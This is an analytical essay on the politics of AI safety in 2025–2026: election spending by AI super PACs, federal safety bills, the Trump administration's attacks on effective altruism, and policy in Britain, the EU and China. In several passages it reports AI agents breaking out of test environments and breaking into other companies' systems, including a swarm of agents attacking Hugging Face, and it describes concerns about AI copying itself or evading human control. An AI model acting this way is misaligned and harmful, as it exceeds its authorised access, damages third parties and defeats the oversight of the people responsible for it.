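In August 2025, opponents of state regulation set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The network wanted light regulation and one national set of AI rules, and it raised over $140 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

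Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network, Public First, to support stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money didn't go to elections. Much of the contest was therefore between people who had made their money from two competing AI companies, and critics who see AI safety as a business strategy can fairly point to this. But other groups spent on the same side, including the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, and a group funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

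The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan after writing the RAISE Act. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries nationwide.

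Leading the Future could claim that it had made an example of Bores, who came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Some of the early attack advertisements criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company that served the immigration authorities, even though one of Palantir's founders was a donor to Leading the Future. These advertisements weren't about AI rules, so the advertisers apparently didn't think that writing an AI safety law would turn Manhattan Democrats against him. But the result doesn't show that voters care about AI safety, because a voter who disliked AI companies could have chosen either man.

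### The November results

According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the whole election cycle. Sledge found that, up to late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He reports that campaign-finance observers commonly attribute this to the industry realizing how unpopular it was. That may be right, but a lobby also has reason to spend on safe seats, because the winners will remember who supported them.

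Safe seats also make a lobby look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If its money had made no difference and its candidates had won half of the competitive races by luck, they would still have won 83 of 92 races, or 90%. The 92% success rate that Fairshake's spokesman boasted of therefore mostly reflects its choice to back favorites.

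White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing total was cryptocurrency money spent on a single Senate race, in Ohio. Without Ohio, the two industries spent less on losers than on winners. The races where AI groups spent money are more informative.

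| Race | AI groups' spending, including primaries | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for the Republican (linked to Leading the Future) | Democrat |
| Michigan, Senate | $1 million for the Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Democrat |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for the Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Democrat |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for the Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Democrat |
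| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for the Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for the Republican (Leading the Future); $612,000 against her (Guardrails Alliance) | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for the Republican (Public First) | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against the Republican (Public First); $977,000 for the Democrat (Larsen's group) | Democrat |
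| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for the Republican (Public First) | Republican |

Democrats won eight of these nine races, regardless of which side the AI groups supported. The Republican whom Public First backed in Alabama lost, as did the one it opposed in Colorado. Democrats had a very good year and took both houses of Congress, which explains the results in the table better than any view of AI does. The groups also spent too little in most of these races to matter much.

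In South Carolina, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline", evidently thinking that an association with the AI industry would hurt Graham. Stan puts the industry's spending there even higher, at $4.8 million. Other Democratic gains in the state suggest a national swing, so nobody can say how many votes the nickname changed.

Voters gave a more direct opinion on data centers, rejecting them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that November, Stan reports. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that opposition to data centers also helped to shape key races, while *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign. Both can be true, because a data center can dominate politics in one county and hardly matter in the next. A vote against one may be about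 electricity bills, water or noise, so it is weak evidence that the voter fears losing control of AI.

The spending is better evidence about donors than about voters. Some investors and executives were willing to spend tens of millions of dollars to avoid state rules, and Anthropic's leaders and a few others were willing to spend money to defend them. The spending has also made some donors less confident. Sam Altman, whose company's president was a major donor, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

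### The bills in Congress

Two members of the House, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, produced the main federal safety bill. Their draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have pre-empted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. It also covered subjects including job training and international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written. The group wanted narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

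On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill devoted to the most advanced models. Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin were among its five original cosponsors. It would require developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, spent about $259,000 supporting Obernolte's re-election. It was evidently comfortable with him even though he had introduced the main safety bill, perhaps because the bill would also replace the state laws it disliked.

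Congress did not pass the bill before the midterms. In late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was one on electricity costs, which News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) describes as relatively toothless.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results.

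Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, an article in Transformer, collects their objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking it, but the draft didn't mention the harm of letting it go ahead.
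- The draft would displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never tighten the rules, so every improvement would need another act of Congress.

Hashim grants that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. He admitted that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was not satisfied, and argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company circulates the bill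 it is asking for, so the draft showed what Anthropic was willing to accept.

Anthropic's record lends some support to the charge of regulatory capture. The company endorsed SB 53, but its own federal draft would have made it hard for the government to stop a dangerous Anthropic model. The charge is much weaker against the safety movement as a whole, because people from that movement led the criticism of the draft. One of the angriest critics was Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

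On 19 November, after the elections, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a stronger proposal, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and give the government emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could pass stricter laws. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justified the bill by pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy stressed outside checks and Utah's freedom to set its own safeguards, and neither her argument nor Jacobs's depends on a view about future generations.

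A proposal with three sponsors and an outline is still far from becoming law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill would still have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so a safety law that Trump opposes would need many Republican votes.

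## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in September 2026

Trump had resisted AI rules since returning to office. In September 2026, after a resignation, officials who shared his view cited effective altruism as the main reason anyone wanted such rules. This is the clearest case so far of people using the label to reject AI safety.

### From a resignation to a slogan

On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By 13 September his posts had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

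Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) quotes his estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he thought the risk from current models was low. His reply is good evidence of what senior people at the company believe, but he had worked at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, before joining Anthropic, so he didn't reach that belief independently of the safety community.

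Company heads then called for slower development. Dario Amodei did so in a 3,800-word essay on Saturday 12 September. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he gave two reasons: AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman agreed in a post that weekend. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also called for a slowdown.

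In Ireland that Sunday, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI a negative force. On Monday 14 September he wrote a string of posts on Truth Social saying that fears of AI "destroying Humanity" were a hoax, like the Russia investigation and his impeachments. The only guardrail AI needed, he wrote, was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview in Los Angeles and assured the audience that the robots would not take over.

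By 15 September, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to Scribner. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that on 16 September an account linked to the department added that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was portraying effective altruists as the enemy.

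David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his name for a network of donors and advocacy groups that he said also included former Biden officials. Fortune reported that he was using the phrase as early as November 2025, ten months before Coxon resigned. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) adds that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September alarm was a "psyop", timed for the elections and for the growing threat from open-source AI.

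In the week of 21 September, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo also covers abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, note in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it names Amodei as a builder of the network but doesn't directly tie these ideas to him.

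Their sources said that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. The heads of four AI companies had asked for a slowdown, and the campaign concentrated on Amodei, whose company has the closest ties to effective altruism. The warnings from Musk and Altman are evidence against the idea that the movement explains the whole episode, because Musk isn't an effective altruist and two people connected with the movement helped to fire Altman in 2023.

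### Hegseth's remark and the Pentagon dispute

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's best-known attack on the movement predates the September campaign. On 27 February 2026, at the height of a contract dispute, he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. Forlini quotes the attack beside the September statements without a date, which makes it look like part of the same campaign.

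Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract prohibited using Anthropic's model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept similar wording. *Same Stance, Different Dance* recounts that Anthropic refused on 26 February, writing that it could not "in good conscience" agree.

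Hegseth announced the next day that he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and did so formally on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a court opinion. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by a 2–1 vote, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

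Neither of Anthropic's conditions had much to do with effective altruism. Civil-liberties groups opposed mass surveillance long before the movement existed, and a person can want a human to decide whom a weapon kills without having any view on future generations. Hegseth also made a serious argument that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should not have a veto. That argument would be just as strong against a company with no connection to effective altruism. Calling the refusal effective altruism did not strengthen the argument and only gave people a reason to dislike those who refused.

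### The administration's case and the replies

The administration's most substantial argument is about China. Trump wrote that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. If American companies lead by eight months and only they pause, for six months, their lead falls to two. Anyone who thinks the leading country will gain a decisive military advantage has reason to fear that.

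Altman answered that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that companies needed the government's help with international coordination. That coordination depends on China's agreement, which nobody can promise. Trump claimed that President Xi had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but Stan (2026) points out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that he didn't say where Xi had announced this. The argument about competition with China is also much stronger against a pause than against incident reports or independent audits, which would delay companies by weeks at most. And because it concerns how to respond to the danger, it could be entirely right even if the danger is real.

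The second argument is economic. Trump called AI and data centers the greatest engine of economic development in history, and stocks slipped on the morning of 14 September at the prospect of a slower build-out. According to Forlini, the administration feared that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies had raised. Supporters of regulation reply that accidents cost money too. Amodei thought an uncontrolled swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though this is one executive's worry, not an independent estimate.

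Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. If they expect the rules to ruin them, the obvious explanation is that they are frightened. Otherwise, the charge of regulatory capture has some merit. Philip Morris, for example, backed the 2009 law that put American tobacco under federal regulation, and its competitors complained that the law would protect its lead. But the charge of regulatory capture contradicts Trump's claim that the rules would drive the companies into oblivion.

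The third argument is about ideological influence. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, made it at length on 14 September in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026). He calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compares its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims a special right to decide everybody's future. Palantir sells AI software to the military, so he has a stake in the debate. He is right that much of the field receives the movement's money. But the Leninist comparison fits badly, because Amodei and Altman were asking an elected government to take some power over their own companies, and most Americans tell pollsters they want that too.

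Rao (2026), a critic with friends inside the movement, offers a better version of the worry in *EA Safety*, arguing that effective altruists are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. They will lower an estimate from 80% to 60%, but seldom ask whether another moral tradition or kind of practical knowledge captures something their framework can't represent. People who think this way now have a lot of influence over how everyone else discusses AI, and Rao wants other institutions to act as a check on that influence.

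This is a good reason to bring other people into AI safety, but not to abandon it. Rao's argument is also hard to test because he defines the group by habits of thought rather than membership, so almost anyone who reaches similar conclusions about AI in a similar way could count as part of it.

Effective altruists mostly replied by defending the movement as a whole. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), a post in the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, credits donors who follow GiveWell's advice with $1.4 billion in gifts that should save more than 340,000 lives. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health had for years received much more of the movement's money than AI. Both are fair answers to "shrimp over families", but they don't address Sankar's complaint that the movement has too much influence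 over AI policy.

The administration's conduct is perhaps the best argument against the "hoax" claim. In June its commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the confrontation ended with the company temporarily taking down its Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). On 14 September Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. An official can believe that a model is dangerous only in foreign hands, but it is difficult to take credit for preventing a danger while believing it is imaginary.

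### The allegation of a coordinated campaign

Some critics went further and said that effective altruists had planned the September alarm. On 15 September the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wants to build AGI, described Coxon's exit as the work of a network with a "well-honed media manipulation playbook". Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere but says he belonged to an organized ideological group before he worked at either company. If so, Coxon's fear is weaker evidence that working inside the labs makes people afraid. But he reportedly gave up a lot by leaving two months before his shares vested, which makes it less likely that his exit was a stunt.

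The fullest allegation appeared on 29 October in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student paper. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown by exploiting the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July. In the letter, 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave it organizational support.

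| Who | Documented link | What the link leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Page Hedley, Guidelight | Account on the movement's forum since 2015; talk at its 2016 conference; director at Longview Philanthropy, 2024–25 | Whether any donor asked for the letter or shaped it |
| Steven Adler, Guidelight | Earlier work at the Roots of Progress Institute; gift to a political committee funded mostly by Public First | Whether he is an effective altruist at all |
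| Encode AI | Money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Whether its donors had any say in the letter |
| Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte | Anthropic ranks second and first among their campaign contributors | Whether the money affected the bills they introduced on 23 July |

Hedley's links to the movement are real and go back a decade, but some of the other links are weak. The *Review* mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund, but FTX collapsed more than a year before Hedley worked at Longview. The Roots of Progress Institute exists to promote technological progress, so a link to it is weak evidence of opposition to AI. American law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so a company's place on a list of contributors reflects gifts from its employees and its political committee.

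The *Review* infers premeditation from these links and from the speed of events. Lieu introduced his bill, which would require a kill switch for AI systems, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But his partner on the bill was Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Obernolte had published a draft of his own AI law in June, before the attack. Biographies and donations can show that people know one another and probably agree, but the *Review* would need something like a message, a budget or a witness to show a hidden plan.

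In a weaker sense, the coordination was open. A letter with 1,300 signatures needs organizers, and this one names the groups that helped. The signers outnumber the 373 safety staff Olson counted at four leading companies by more than three to one, so most of them probably had other jobs, as Coxon did. Hedley, Adler and Encode AI don't appear to have responded publicly to the allegation.

### Reactions on the right

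Leading Republicans backed Trump at once, with Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson both supporting him by 15 September. Parts of the conservative press also backed him. The *New York Post* called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The attacks continued into December, when the conservative site Townhall ran Atwell's column *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026).

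But the right had disagreed about AI well before September. In December 2025, Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025) described Trump's enthusiasm as Republican orthodoxy but named Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon as dissenters warning about jobs, children and safety. In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter asking the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. This requirement would be stricter than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and close to the licensing Hawley proposed in 2023.

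Humans First, the group behind the letter, is an example of how the label is used against conservatives. Effective altruists were involved in its origins, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some Trump allies therefore suspect it is a front for rich donors. Sacks has called it a shadowy effort by effective altruists to turn the right against the AI industry. The suspicion about its origins may be fair, but Bannon and the other signers are not effective altruists, and nobody has explained why they would sign something they didn't believe.

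The campaign did not end Republican work on AI safety in Congress. Celeste Maloy of Utah helped publish the outline of the SAFE AI Act two months after Trump's posts. The Institute for Family Studies also signed its letter about catastrophic risk two days after the posts. These examples involve only a few people and groups, and Maloy has not yet voted against the president on AI safety. No prominent religious leader seems to have publicly taken a side on effective altruism itself.

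The military's policy changed less than its slogans suggest. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, its targeting system. But the order to remove them dates from 6 March, and its 180-day deadline passed on 2 September, six days before Coxon resigned. The appeals court then ruled on whether the department could treat one supplier as a risk, which didn't require it to decide whether advanced AI is dangerous.

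Some dislike of the movement crosses party lines. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit". Robinson said the attention had made people curious, and pointed to attendance at the movement's New York conference in October. He has an interest in saying so, but the campaign made a little-known philosophy famous and could well have won it some recruits.

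### What the polls can't show

Forlini writes that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the campaign began, and cites the 63% in Politico's poll. But interviews for that poll began the day before Trump's posts and ended before most people could have heard of "Americanism, not effective altruism".

A poll from late September has a different problem. Coxon's posts, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply all came within six days, so a comparison of opinion before and after that week measures everything at once:

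change in concern = effect of the warnings + effect of the campaign + effect of other news

A two-point rise in concern would not show whether the campaign worked. The warnings could have raised concern by two points while the campaign had no effect, or raised it by eight while the campaign lowered it by six. Similarly, more than half of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast at the end of September, but the share might have been higher without Trump's posts.

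Comparing Republicans with Democrats doesn't solve this, because the two groups follow different news and may have reacted differently to the warnings. Interviewing the same people on 7, 13 and 20 September would have helped only partly, because many people heard the attack and the warning in the same story. Reporters who covered the slogan usually had to explain what effective altruists were afraid of. An experiment could still separate the two effects by showing Trump's posts to a random half of a sample, then showing the executives' warnings to a random half of those who saw the posts and a random half of those who didn't.

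## Governments outside the United States

Americans heard from effective altruists, their opponents and the AI companies at once, so it is hard to tell who persuaded whom. Other countries offer a rough test. If AI safety were only an effective altruist concern, governments should ignore it wherever the movement is weak. China, which has very few effective altruists, is a better test case than Britain, where the movement began at Oxford.

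David Sacks has argued the opposite by comparing countries. According to Fortune, he cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and blamed the difference on "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy. But when the polling firm Ipsos asked a very similar question in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks. The gap was already 43 points, and American opinion improved slightly while the donors' spending was rising.

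### Britain's summit and institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce on advanced AI inside its science ministry. The ministry employed one researcher in the subject when the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived that June. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) lists seven advisers and two academics who would help with research. Three of the advisers worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The others included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

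Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), a hostile account published two days before the summit, documents effective altruist ties for two of these nine people. Christiano sat on the board of Ought, a research group that took $5 million from FTX's fund. The article alleges that David Krueger, one of the academics, "personally" received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies, but academics usually spend such grants on their laboratories. It also criticizes links to Google DeepMind, whose co-founders had invested in another adviser's company. The article shows who had access but doesn't identify a decision that these ties changed.

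The taskforce's choice of partners is stronger evidence of the movement's influence. It named six outside organizations, and Open Philanthropy had funded at least four of them: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the research institute RAND. Christiano, who advised the taskforce, also had a stake in ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities and belonged to a center he had co-founded. A government that wanted to test for catastrophic risks quickly had few other organizations to choose from, because the movement had funded most of the people who knew how.

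Sunak had other reasons to be interested. The New Statesman reported that he wanted light regulation to attract AI companies' European headquarters, and a summit to make Britain a world leader on the subject. He held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, which reported that 28 countries, including the United States and China, backed the resulting declaration. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

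At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, as Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) recounts. They included firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. France then hosted an "AI Action Summit" in 2025 and India an "AI Impact Summit" in 2026. Both titles dropped the word "safety", which suggests that most governments had limited enthusiasm for Britain's original subject.

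### From "Safety" to "Security"

Britain also dropped the word "safety". On 14 February 2025 the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse, and said that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". In the same week Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on open and ethical AI. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described these moves as a hint that Britain would follow the United States towards lighter regulation.

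Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and he seems to have been right about its work on catastrophic risk. Ten days later a minister told the House of Commons that danger might come "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's research questions still included whether AI systems could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. By then the institute's interim director was a former GCHQ official.

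The other tradition lost out, because the agency dropped its focus on bias in AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the change could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. This supports the complaint of Gebru and others that defining safety in terms of catastrophe pushes aside their own definition, at least inside one institution. The change also counts against the view that catastrophic risk is a fashion effective altruists introduced, because ministers kept the research on it even after they dropped the word "safety".

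Effective altruists helped to build Britain's AI safety institutions but were not confident that these would last. In 2026 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving and has close ties to the movement, warned that political support for the institutions had weakened and that a government could dismantle them quickly. Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, and in October his government promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, nearly twice its annual budget of £66 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

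On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what he wants from a "Manchester Compact" between the G20 countries, which Britain will chair in 2027:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
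- developers disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main source was a letter from the institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's judgment that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute remained "highly uncertain". The institute also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A cyberattack, apparently carried out with the help of AI, gave Burnham a more ordinary reason for alarm. It had just forced the ministry that pays British pensions and benefits to take services offline.

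The British case offers evidence for both sides. Prime ministers from two parties have funded this work with public money, and neither Sunak nor Burnham is an effective altruist. But Burnham took his warning from an institute that people with ties to the movement helped to create. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and she had earlier worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The UK government lists Canadian and Australian public bodies, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as backers of its AI institute's alignment research fund, alongside the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of the movement's donors. A skeptic therefore has more reason to trust the AI institute's tests than the prime minister's agreement with its conclusions.

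### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring and policing. It set no specific duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything. The Future of Life Institute lobbied to add some, as did researchers who reject much of its outlook. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI, with more than 50 signatories, including Timnit Gebru.

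That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European companies such as France's Mistral. They lost the main point. Under the final law, the Commission presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. Its developer must:

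- test the model, including by having people attack it;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The law's preamble lists biological weapons, models that copy themselves and harmful bias in the same paragraph. The European coalition didn't have to agree on which mattered most, because a duty to test a model before selling it helps against all three. Effective altruists and their allies helped win these rules, but they could not have done it alone.

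On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other companies' systems during testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the rules' enforcement. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month.

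The Commission's inquiry is good evidence that AI safety can become ordinary regulatory work, because officials need no theory about superintelligence to ask why a company's software broke into somebody else's computers. It is weaker evidence that officials worry about extinction, since the Commission would presumably investigate a break-in even if its staff thought the idea of an AI takeover absurd.

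### China

Chinese officials were calling for controllable AI before Western safety groups had much contact with them. The national AI plan of 2017 called for "safe, reliable and controllable" development, and official ethical norms in 2021 said that humans should stay in control. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that also called for controllable AI.

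Such phrases are easy to misread. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a translator can make the same document seem to be about catastrophic AI risk or about state security. "Controllable" can mean that people can switch a machine off or that the state can supervise its output. China's binding rules for chatbots, in force since August 2023, are largely about content and include a ban on material that undermines the socialist system.

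Censorship can't account for a later document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese national standards committee published in September 2024. It warned that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. A second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its basic principles. Although the framework is non-binding guidance, it plainly describes the danger that worried Good and Bostrom.

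Several leading Chinese scientists already considered AI a possible extinction risk in 2023. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, and Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the extinction statement that May. From October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists also met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Safe AI Forum, a Western non-profit, runs these dialogues, and Open Philanthropy has recommended $1.17 million in grants to the forum.

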